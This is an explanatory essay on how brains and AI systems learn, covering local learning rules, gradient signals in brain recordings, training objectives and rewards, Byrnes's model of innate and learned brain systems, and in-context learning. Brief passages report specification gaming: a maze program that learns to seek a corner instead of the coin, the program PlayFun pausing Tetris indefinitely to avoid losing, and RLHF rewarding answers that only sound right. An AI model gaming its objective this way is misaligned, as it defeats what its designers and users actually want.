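All these examples treat the input as fixed while the network learns. But speech and movement unfold over time, so an error now may come from something a neuron did a moment ago. The usual solution in AI is backpropagation through time, which records the network's activity and then sends errors backwards through the recording. *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* (Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) proposes a way to approximate backpropagation through time without a recording.

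A neuron's membrane responds slowly, so its voltage u lags behind its input. But a neuron's firing rate can also depend on how fast the voltage is changing:

r = φ(u + τ × du/dt)

where φ converts voltage into firing and τ sets how far ahead the neuron extrapolates. If u is 0.5 and rising by 10 per second, a τ of 10 milliseconds makes the neuron fire as if u were already 0.6. The paper calls this prospective coding, which is unrelated to prospective configuration despite the name.

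In the theory, each neuron that represents a signal has a matching error neuron with the two time constants swapped. If the first neuron delays a signal, the error neuron advances the error by the same amount, so the error lines up with the activity that caused it. For example, a membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds delays a signal that oscillates ten times a second by about 9 milliseconds, so the error neuron shifts the error about 9 milliseconds earlier. Ellenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this only works for signals smooth enough to extrapolate.

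The error in this example has the right timing but the wrong size. At ten oscillations per second it is 1.4 times as large as in backpropagation through time, and at 50 per second it is nearly 11 times as large. Its sign stays correct, though, and much of the fast part averages out over time. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026) derives the theory more generally, and *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) suggests that learning the return weights in a suitable way could correct the size.

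Ellenberger and colleagues tested a chain of two slow neurons that had to copy the output of a similar chain with different weights and time constants. Their method learned both the weights and the time constants. Ordinary backpropagation failed because its errors became misaligned in time with the neurons' inputs. Backpropagation through time succeeded when it recorded a long enough stretch of activity, but stalled or diverged when the recording was too short.

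### The forward-forward rule

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from the same 2022 paper as mortal computation, sends no error backwards. The network processes real examples and false ones, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "3". Each layer is trained separately to be very active for real examples and less active for false ones. Activity is the sum of the squares of the layer's outputs, so outputs of 1 and 2 give 5. The logistic function converts the difference between the activity and a threshold into a probability that the example is real, which is 0.88 if the threshold is 3. Training raises this probability for real examples by strengthening connections between active units, much as Hebb proposed, and lowers it for false ones by weakening those connections.

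Each layer also rescales its outputs before passing them on, so that the next layer can't copy the answer from their overall size. The rule needs no return path or stored activity for a backward run, but the brain would need a way to produce false examples and to reverse the direction of learning when it processes them. Early layers also can't learn what would be most useful to later ones, information that backpropagation gives them directly.

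### What would distinguish the proposals

| Proposal | Where the error is | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | A separate signal through fixed return synapses | Forward synapses grow to resemble return synapses that don't change |
| Predictive coding | Separate error neurons | These neurons fall quiet when predictions are right |
| Prospective configuration | The gap between activity before and after settling | Activity moves to its future pattern before synapses change, and some correct associations get stronger |
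| Temporal derivative | The change in activity from prediction to outcome | Rising activity strengthens a synapse, while steady activity leaves it alone, however high it is |
| Learning through time | Error neurons that run ahead of their input | An error neuron's advance matches its partner's delay |
| Forward-forward | Each layer's own activity | Learning reverses direction for false examples |

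Predictive coding and prospective configuration overlap, because Song and colleagues ran most of their simulations in predictive coding networks. The theory of learning through time also uses error neurons. The evidence for these neurons is disputed. O'Reilly finds no significant evidence that the cortex separates errors from other signals, while *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites mismatch responses in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. Both can be right about the data, because a neuron that responds strongly to a surprising stimulus may also represent that stimulus.

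### Looking for gradients in brain recordings

If error neurons carry something like backpropagation's gradients, brain recordings should show it. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for these signals in recordings of people viewing photographs. One set came from eight people in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where the brain is active. The other came from four people and used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields to show when the brain is active.

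The researchers gave the same photographs to DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They recorded the forward activations in each of its 12 layers and the gradients that backpropagation would use for learning. For each set of numbers, they fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's response and tested it on photographs they hadn't used for the fitting. They repeated the analysis with seven other vision models.

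The gradients from all eight models predicted brain activity. Adding them to the forward activations gave better predictions than the activations alone, most clearly in the later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared. In DINOv3, this improvement peaked after 10,000 of 500,000 training steps and then declined.

However, the gradients did not match brain areas in the expected order. In the forward direction, the model's early layers best matched areas near the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and later layers matched areas further away (the correlation between layer and distance was +0.35). If the brain computed gradients along the same hierarchy, the later layers' gradients should also have matched the more distant areas. Instead, the correlation was −0.27, so the later layers' gradients tended to match areas closer to the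 primary visual cortex. These correlations are for DINOv3, but the pooled analysis of all eight models gave a similar pattern.

The timing didn't fit backpropagation either. In the MEG data, matches with the forward activations peaked in layer order, earliest first. Matches with the gradients should have peaked in reverse order, since backpropagation starts at the last layer. Instead, they peaked together for all layers, at the same time as the match with the last layer's forward activations.

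The negative correlation is fairly weak evidence (p = 0.04). The absence of a backward sequence is more persuasive, because the same recordings showed a forward one. Raugel and colleagues conclude that the brain and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, but their method has several limits.

The most serious problem is that a gradient depends on the loss. DINOv3's loss measures how far one network's output is from that of a second, slowly changing copy. There is no reason for a brain to compute this, and if it used backpropagation to reduce some other error, its gradients would look different. The viewers also weren't learning the model's task, so there may have been little error to send back. Raugel and colleagues describe the recordings as passive viewing, although the people in the scanner were doing a picture-recognition task and the MEG participants had to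 keep their eyes still.

Neither method can measure changes at synapses or separate the layers of the cortex, where some theories place error neurons and their partners side by side. The better predictions from gradients also don't establish that the brain computes gradients, because a gradient is a complicated function of the picture and may contain visual information that helps predict activity anyway.

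The results count most against the idea that the brain finishes a forward pass and then sends errors back area by area. The error neurons that Ellenberger and colleagues propose work continuously and extrapolate, so they wouldn't necessarily produce a clear backward sequence. O'Reilly's theory doesn't predict separate gradient signals.

### How far local rules have scaled

Lillicrap and colleagues trained a feedback-alignment network with three hidden layers of 1,500 units to recognize digits. It had about 5.7 million weights, and DeepSeek-V4 has roughly 280,000 times as many. The network's error rate on this easy test was 1.8%, but plain feedback alignment falls far behind backpropagation on ImageNet, which is much harder.

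Biologically detailed models have also struggled with deeper networks. In simulations for *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, published in April 2026, earlier models that compute errors inside dendrites didn't scale beyond two cortical areas. The paper's model, which has separate error neurons, learned across many areas about as well as ordinary networks of the same kind. Unlike the models in many earlier studies, it did this without simplifying its dynamics as it grew. This is one of the strongest recent results for a biologically plausible rule, but its tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, are far smaller than language modelling.

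Al Mubasher and Awad's August 2026 survey finds that the largest successes all depend on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. The way networks learn has changed much less over the years than the networks themselves, which have gained attention, memory and spikes. Large spiking networks, for example, mostly use surrogate gradients, which replace the abrupt jump of a spike with a smooth curve. The survey classes feedback alignment as an approximate gradient method, so its successes are partly evidence for gradient-based learning.

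Hardware has probably widened the gap between local learning rules and backpropagation, because GPUs handle sparse local updates less efficiently than backpropagation's large, regular calculations. A local rule may therefore look worse on a GPU than it would on a chip designed for it. Slow hardware can't explain the whole gap, though, because feedback alignment would make the same errors on ImageNet on a faster machine.

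### Whether success in machines is evidence about the brain

O'Reilly's main argument is that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, because any theory of how the cortex learns has to explain how it reaches human-level intelligence, and backpropagation is the only method that has shown this kind of power. O'Reilly calls this "essentially an open-and-shut case" and concludes that the only remaining question is how the cortex does it.

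Backpropagation's success in machines doesn't show that the cortex uses it. Engineers have tried only some of the possible learning rules, mostly on hardware that favours backpropagation. Song and colleagues also point out that backpropagation needs many more exposures to a stimulus than brains do and tends to overwrite old knowledge. In *How AI Can Learn Better* (Nickl, 2026), the Zurich neuroscientist Benjamin Grewe says that the brain probably doesn't use conventional deep learning. Grewe thinks it makes no sense for every synapse to change with every new task. But Grewe's alternative, which uses local learning rules and separate modules, is at an early stage and has been tried on simple problems such as predicting how bodies move under gravity.

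O'Reilly's argument makes purely Hebbian learning an unlikely explanation of how the cortex learns complex skills, because nobody has shown that it can train deep networks well. The argument is much less help in choosing between proposals that send useful information to early layers, including prospective configuration, whose updates can be close to the gradient. Any rule that reliably reduces a loss in small steps has to follow the gradient to some extent, so such a rule would almost certainly fit a broad enough version of the hypothesis.

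The claim that the brain approximates backpropagation can be tested only if it specifies how small the angle is between the brain's synaptic changes and the gradient, and which neurons carry the error. Measuring that angle requires knowing the loss. Francioni and colleagues could compare dendritic signals with an error because they had defined the error themselves. For a mouse looking for food or a child learning to talk, nobody knows exactly what loss the brain reduces, or whether there is only one.

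## What each system is trained to do

The "goal" of an animal or a language model can mean three things. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, usually an average or total over many occasions. A reward is a signal that the learner receives at one moment. A learned goal is what the trained system ends up pursuing.

Suppose a program learns to move through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 when it touches a coin and 0 at every other step, and the objective is the average reward per maze. In every training maze, the coin is in the top right corner. A program that heads for the coin and one that heads for the corner get the same rewards, so training favours neither. If the developers move the coin to the bottom left, the program that heads for the corner still goes to the top right and gets no reward, because its learned goal was the corner.

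A program can also meet its objective in a way its designers didn't want. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, mentions a game-playing program called PlayFun that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

People's learned goals can differ greatly from the rewards that produced them. In part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes separates innate drives from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. People have no innate reward for being free of debt. They develop that goal from drives such as hunger or the desire for status, and from what they have learned about money.

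| | Maze program | Language model in pretraining | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average reward per maze | Average error in predicting the next token | Unknown |
| Reward at a moment | 1 for touching the coin | None | Sweetness, warmth, relief from pain |
| Learned goal | Reaching the corner | Disputed, if it has one | Getting out of debt |

### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the loss for one token is

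L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "door" 0.6 after "The key opens the" and the text continues with "door", the loss is 0.51. If the text continues with "lock", which the model gave 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The objective is the average over all the training text. With probabilities of 0.05 for "key", 0.2 for "opens", 0.5 for "the" and 0.6 for "door", the losses are 3.00, 1.61, 0.69 and 0.51, which average 1.45.

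A model minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in the text, which isn't the same as giving the best answer. Suppose a sentence continues with "door" 75% of the time and "lock" 25%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for a model that assigns 0.95 and 0.05. Likewise, if three quarters of writers make the same mistake in some context, a model minimizes its loss by repeating the mistake with a probability of 0.75.

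During pretraining, the model's predictions also don't affect its next input. Even if the model gives "lock" the highest probability, the next input contains "door" if that is the next word in the text.

### What ratings and checked answers add

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. That network's score is the reward for each new answer the model writes. An answer that merely sounds right to the raters can therefore earn more than one that is right. A common objective is

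average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If D is the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Say β is 0.5, one answer has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. If the good answer started at 10%, it rises to 45%. If it started at one in a million, it rises only to about seven in a million. With a penalty of this size, RLHF mostly selects among answers that the model was already fairly likely to write.

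Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks instead, as the last stage of Olmo 3's training often did. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If correct attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. An attempt that contains a mistake but reaches the right answer by luck gets the same weight as a flawless one. If all eight are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of getting a correct attempt in eight, so pretraining first has to bring it fairly close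 to solving the problem.

Byrnes uses a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much each training stage contributes. He guesses that the chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Going from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 30% takes about 164 doublings, and 156 of them, or 95%, come from pretraining. Byrnes puts pretraining's share at 99% and describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns over others.

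This way of counting probably understates reinforcement learning's contribution. The share depends on a starting figure that nobody has measured, and over the last eight doublings a model goes from almost never succeeding to often succeeding. Reinforcement learning can also build on itself, since each improvement produces more correct attempts to learn from. Byrnes accepts that the rule of thumb may stop being accurate as RLVR grows.

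### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered two of AI's three main ingredients, architectures and learning rules, but have explored the third, training signals, the least. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told Patel that machine learning favours mathematically simple loss functions, whereas evolution may have produced many specific ones for different brain areas and stages of development. Marblestone also said that the brain's training signals are hard to study separately while nobody knows its learning rule or how its areas connect.

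Marblestone's account of these signals builds on Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless at first, like those of a network with random weights, and improve with experience. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is mostly innate, runs reflexes that have to work from birth, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

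In this model, animals evolved rewards for things that usually help them survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and company. Survival and reproduction themselves would be poor training signals because the feedback would come too late for the animal to use. The rewards differ between species, so similar learning machinery can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a human who cares about social status. In the same way, one algorithm can learn chess or Go depending on its data and rewards.

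The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. An expanding dark shape overhead often means that a bird is diving at a mouse, and mice seem to have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. Byrnes argues that the genome can't connect this escape response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody can predict which of its neurons will represent dark shapes. The superior colliculus, an older visual area in the brainstem, can detect the shape instead.

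### How thought assessors could work

The same wiring problem arises for anything a person learns to care about. Marblestone gives the example of embarrassment at making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Shame is an innate response, but the genome contains no description of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with thought assessors, learned predictors that each forecast one signal from the steering subsystem. Marblestone explains the idea with a spider:

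1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person. The superior colliculus detects it, and the steering subsystem triggers a flinch.
2. A signal that the flinch has happened goes to a thought assessor, probably in the amygdala or striatum, and serves as the target for its prediction.
3. The assessor has inputs from many neurons in the cortex. Inputs that were active just before the flinch and help to predict it get stronger, and unhelpful ones get weaker.
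4. Later, somebody says that there is a spider on the person's back. The neurons that represent spiders become active, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the steering subsystem responds with fear.
5. The fear makes the current thought or plan less attractive, so the person learns to avoid places where there might be spiders.

Step 3 can work with a very simple learning rule. Suppose an assessor has one input for "spider" and one for "kitchen", both with weights of 0, and each active input's weight changes by half the prediction error. A spider in the kitchen causes a flinch, which counts as 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. An empty kitchen causes no flinch, so the prediction of 0.5 is too high and the "kitchen" weight falls to 0.25. After three rounds of both events, the weights are 0.72 for "spider" and 0.14 for "kitchen". The "spider" input alone now produces a strong prediction, although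 the steering subsystem has no concept of a spider.

In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem accepts an assessor's prediction unless it has better information, in which case it overrides the prediction. For example, someone cold who goes upstairs for a sweater keeps walking because they expect to get warm, even though they aren't warm yet. Once they put the sweater on, whether it warms them confirms or corrects the prediction.

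Byrnes suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of assessors. One of them predicts valence, roughly how good or bad a thought is overall. An experiment on rats shows why predicting valence alone might not be enough. The rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water, and they turned away from the lever. When the researchers later made the rats short of salt, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the salt in that state. A predictor trained only on how unpleasant the salt had been would still have given the lever a low value. A separate prediction of a salty taste, combined with an innate response to salt shortage, would explain the change.

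### Evidence from mice, flies and songbirds

Marblestone's first evidence is the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also led Chen and Macosko to propose that these regions are largely innate. A teacher with many innate rules should need many specialised circuits. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei into 4,998 clusters by which genes were active. They counted how many cell types it took to fill 95% of the mapped sites in each brain structure. The midbrain, the top of the brainstem, was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

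However, the brainstem could need many cell types to control basic body functions, even without any teaching signals. *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?* (2024) considers whether a better anatomical model could explain how so many types arise where they do. Even a complete explanation would not show what the cells are for.

The fruit fly provides more direct evidence that a brain can have many separate teaching signals. Flies learn to associate smells with rewards and punishments in a structure called the mushroom body. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic* (2014) identifies 20 types of dopamine neuron in this structure. About 2,000 neurons carry sensory information through its 15 compartments. Each type of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two compartments, so different compartments can learn different things about the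 same smell.

*Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* (2020) divides the dopamine neurons within a single compartment into five subtypes with different inputs. One subtype gets direct feedback from the mushroom body's output and helps the fly revise a memory. This resembles the loop in Byrnes's model, in which learned predictions influence the signals that train them. But the fly results concern smells and simple outcomes such as sugar, which are much simpler than embarrassment in front of a scientist.

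Songbirds show that a brain can generate a reward by judging its own performance. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, usually by 35 days of age, then practises for weeks without being fed for good attempts. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in the part of the basal ganglia used for singing. Dopamine rose when an attempt at a syllable was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than its recent attempts were, and fell when it was further away. These changes also predicted the direction in which the song later developed.

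Marblestone describes these signals as a comparison with the tutor's song, but Kasdin and colleagues mainly measured how close each attempt was to the song the bird ended up singing. The two songs are usually similar, and dopamine was also higher when an attempt included a newly acquired element of the tutor's syllable. The recordings show only a correlation, but in earlier experiments, artificially activating dopamine signals after high-pitched versions of a syllable made adult birds sing it higher.

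The bird's rewards also depend on its situation. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) found that when a male sings to a female, dopamine responds less to his mistakes and more to social feedback. This supports Byrnes's idea that the brain computes its rewards from several sources. Dopamine has other functions in song. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* (Xiao and Roberts, 2026) found that blocking dopamine signals at the start of songs in adult birds made the songs gradually deteriorate.

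These findings make it very likely that brains have many training signals and that some depend on learned information. Thought assessors are still a conjecture. Nobody has identified a set of them in a mammal, established how many there are or traced how one connects a learned concept such as "friend" to an innate response. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and expects that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects.

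### Prediction error in place of reward

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain mainly works to reduce prediction error and needs no separate reward. The brain can reduce the error by changing either its prediction or the world. If it predicts a body temperature of 37 °C but senses 36 °C, it can lower the prediction or make the body shiver. In these theories, hunger is a difference between the energy level the brain predicts and the one it detects.

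A well-known objection to the theory is that an animal could avoid nearly all surprises by staying in a dark, quiet room. Defenders reply that the animal also predicts being fed and warm, so staying there would soon produce large prediction errors. But evidence must not easily change those predictions, or a starving animal would learn to predict starvation. A prediction that evolution has fixed in this way functions almost like an innate reward, so the theory still needs something like a steering subsystem, described in different terms.

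*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how prediction could produce the songbird's reward. The simulated network hears the tutor's song together with timing signals from brain areas that control singing, and it learns to cancel the song. If the tutor's note has a strength of 0.8 in some frequency band, the network learns to subtract 0.8. When the young bird later sings the note at 0.8, nothing remains, but if it sings at 0.5, the remaining −0.3 serves as an error signal.

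Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the network with recordings from adult finches that heard bursts of noise while singing or had lost their hearing. The version that learned through inhibitory neurons matched the recordings best. Its error signal was good enough to train a simple reinforcement learner to copy real songs. So one circuit could both memorise the tutor's song and evaluate the pupil's singing, without being given a measure of song quality. The model still needs reinforcement learning to turn the error into better singing, and the bird needs some innate reason to treat this error as bad.

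Byrnes and Marblestone also give prediction a large role. Marblestone suggests that each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model mainly predicts what comes next. They disagree with predictive processing mainly about what makes an animal act on one prediction rather than another.

### From observation to behaviour

Whatever the brain's training signals are, its predictions and its actions take different forms, whereas a language model's predictions and outputs come from the same probabilities. When "door" appears in a certain context during pretraining, training raises the probability of "door" there. When someone later uses the model, the program picks its output from those probabilities, so the model becomes more likely to produce the words it was trained to predict. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations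 into behavior".

Hearing a word may help a brain predict its sound, but to say the word, the brain must also learn which signals to dozens of muscles produce that sound. Transformers avoid this problem only because their input and output are both text. Similarly, a network trained to predict video of a person skateboarding would not produce the muscle commands for skateboarding.

Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model has no comparable step, so it will continue a text by a despised author as readily as one by an admired author, provided the context makes clear whose text it is.

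Much of human imitation fits this account. People can recognise a foreign accent or the sound of a violin long before they can produce it, if they ever can, so accurate prediction isn't sufficient for production. Babies babble for months before they talk. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025) notes that humans and songbirds both need to hear themselves to learn to vocalise. That would be strange if hearing others directly produced the right commands.

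Other cases fit less well. People pick up the accent of a new town without intending to, and sometimes while trying not to. Byrnes can attribute this to an unconscious social reward, but if any imitation can count as unconsciously wanted, everyday examples can't refute the theory. Fluent speakers can also repeat a stranger's sentence almost as fast as they hear it. They have already learned to connect sounds with movements, so once they predict a word, they may need to do little more to say it. The contrast with pretraining is therefore clearest while someone is still learning a skill.

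A better test is to disrupt the reward signal and see whether copying suffers. Kasdin and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting dopamine in the singing-related basal ganglia of adult finches impaired their ability to adjust the pitch of a syllable. No such experiment settles the question for people. Vikram Gadagkar, who worked on both the courtship and the song-learning studies, told Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute in 2023 that it was still a big question whether similar systems help people learn to speak.

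## What a model with fixed weights can still learn

A young finch's synapses change as it practises its song. A deployed language model also gets corrections, from its users, but they leave its weights exactly as they were. For each token it writes, the model computes

p = f(W, c)

where W is its weights, c is the context (the text in its window) and p is the list of probabilities for the next token. Under fixed-weight deployment, only c can change between one release and the next, so anything the model learns in that time has to enter through c.

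### What persists between conversations

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant on Monday that Heron is the company's billing database and that nobody may change it on a Friday. For the rest of that conversation, the model can use those words, through attention, as it processes each token. When the conversation ends, the activations are discarded. A new conversation on Tuesday starts from the same weights and the developer's standing instructions, neither of which includes what the programmer said about Heron.

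The simplest remedy is for a program to save the two facts about Heron in a file and paste them into the context of each new conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude remembers its users this way, by consulting a separate database.

Larger collections need retrieval. A company with 100,000 passages of 200 tokens each has 20 million tokens of text, 20 times what fits in DeepSeek-V4's window. A retrieval program turns each passage into a vector that roughly represents its topic, does the same with the user's question, and puts the passages with the most similar vectors into the context. Ten passages take up 2,000 tokens. But if the programmer asks, "Can I switch to the new invoice format this afternoon?", the question contains neither "Heron" nor "Friday", so the search may miss the rule, and the model will then answer as if the rule didn't exist.

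| Where the information is | After the conversation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Nothing new enters until the next version |
| Context and activations | Lost, unless a program saves the text | The size of the window |
| Notes | Kept and pasted into later conversations | The model has to process them again each time |
| Documents with retrieval | Kept, but used only when a search finds them | The search can miss what matters |

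In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, Hernández-Lobato (2026) criticises this arrangement because the model processes the same information again for every request and then discards the result. With 2,000 tokens of notes and 500 requests, the model would process a million tokens of notes, although providers can reduce the computation by storing the keys and values for repeated text.

Transformer compares a model with fixed weights to the main character in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison slightly overstates what the model can retain. People with this condition, anterograde amnesia, can often still improve at a motor skill over several days, even if they don't remember practising, but the model starts every conversation with the same skills.

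### Whether any developer serves a model that learns during use

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to offer a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the reasoning models companies use do not learn continuously and, like new employees, need the same guidance repeatedly. Noeri, a startup founded by two Stanford professors, said in November that today's models are frozen after training. Devotion and Noeri each sell a remedy, so both have a commercial interest in these descriptions. But *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), published in July by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), similarly reported that no team had fully managed to feed a model's experience in use back into its weights.

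The nearest case to learning during use is Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens of user interactions, turning users' reactions into rewards, updating all the weights and testing the result before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so the model may change between morning and afternoon, though each user still works with a frozen model. Researchers have also proposed models that rewrite some of their weights during a session. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model that edited its own weights in an experiment.

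### How a frozen layer can learn from examples

Language models can still improve at a task within one conversation. Given a few worked examples, a model will often handle the next case correctly, even if the task is unusual. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the clearest accounts of how it could work. It shows that a single attention layer with fixed weights can produce the same prediction as a model that has just taken a step of gradient descent.

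Suppose the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict y when x is 3. The ordinary way to learn this is to fit a model y = wx. With w starting at 0 and the loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent gives

w = η × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂) = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

where η is a step size of 0.2. The prediction for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6.

Now take an attention layer that uses each x as a key, each y as a value and the new input, 3, as the query. In linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the scores are simply 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the total by 0.2:

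0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6

The two methods agree for any examples, because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. With (1, 3) and (2, 6) in the context instead, both give 9. The layer's weights are the same in both cases. They contain the step size and the instruction to compare inputs, but the slope of 2 or 3 exists only implicitly, in the activations, and is gone when the context is. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the errors instead of adding them, so with two examples their step size would have to be 0.4.)

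More layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.1, one layer predicts 3, two layers predict 4.5 and three predict 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6.

To test whether training would produce such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained one on a long series of small problems, each with a new random linear rule and, in most experiments, ten examples. After correcting for scale, they found that the trained weights closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent, with the errors of both growing together when inputs were larger than in training. For instance, if the examples above were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule would be the same, but a step of 0.2 would be far too large and both methods would predict 24. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the best possible single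 layer of linear attention on such problems is one that takes a gradient step.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. In text, an input and its answer are separate tokens, so a network first has to bring them together. A two-layer network learned to copy neighbouring tokens into one place in its first layer and take the gradient step in its second. It needed softmax in the first layer to learn the copying.

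### What large models and people do with examples

These networks were tiny and did only regression. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to pretrained GPT models and found that learning from examples in the prompt resembled training on the same examples in several ways. But Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that each changed the model's output probabilities differently. How well the two agreed also depended on the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues call their equivalence an open hypothesis.

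Researchers later looked for the parts of a large model that do the learning. An induction head is an attention unit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. It can repeat a name this way, but it can't continue "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" because "slow" appears nowhere in the prompt. A function-vector head produces an activation that represents the task, in this case giving the opposite. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled each kind of head in 12 language models. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

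*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that carry out induction on abstract patterns, such as "the third item repeats the first", and suggests that their outputs are a kind of function vector. So large models probably don't rely on one general method like gradient descent. For many tasks, the examples seem to help the model identify what it should do, using abilities already in its weights. Those abilities can be quite general. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 numerical examples of linear and non-linear functions and found that they could predict new values well without changing their weights.

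Whether a network learns to use its context depends on its training data. Memorising is enough when the same items keep coming back, but when the items are always new, the network needs a rule it can find in the current sequence. Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared Sensitivity to Data Distribution during Learning in Humans and Transformer Networks*, gave people and small transformers the same kind of rule-learning task and varied the mix of repeated and new items. In both groups, repetition favoured recall and variety favoured applying the rule to new items, while a balanced mix produced both abilities. The order of the examples mattered only for people, who did better if they saw varied examples early.

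This similarity is in what people and transformers learn from their data, and may not extend to how they learn it. The transformer uses its weights for recall and holds the rule for the current sequence in its activations. A person's synapses change while they work out a rule, and some of those changes may last for days.

### Byrnes's argument about a frozen imitator

Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can replace a few weight updates, but he claims it can't replace millions of them. His example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout.

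The program is a deep Q-network, which starts with random weights and improves by reinforcement learning over a million steps. The developers train a transformer to predict each next move throughout this process, which is imitative learning in the same sense as pretraining on text. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play, using its own moves as input. It might well imitate a beginner or an expert at Breakout, since its training data included both. But to imitate the Q-network's learning, it would have to use its activations alone to reproduce the effects of a million weight updates in another network.

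An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the one that the deep Q-network runs, and run it too. Training a transformer searches only the much smaller set of functions that a transformer with fixed weights can compute. The result will be whichever of these comes closest to the deep Q-network's behaviour.

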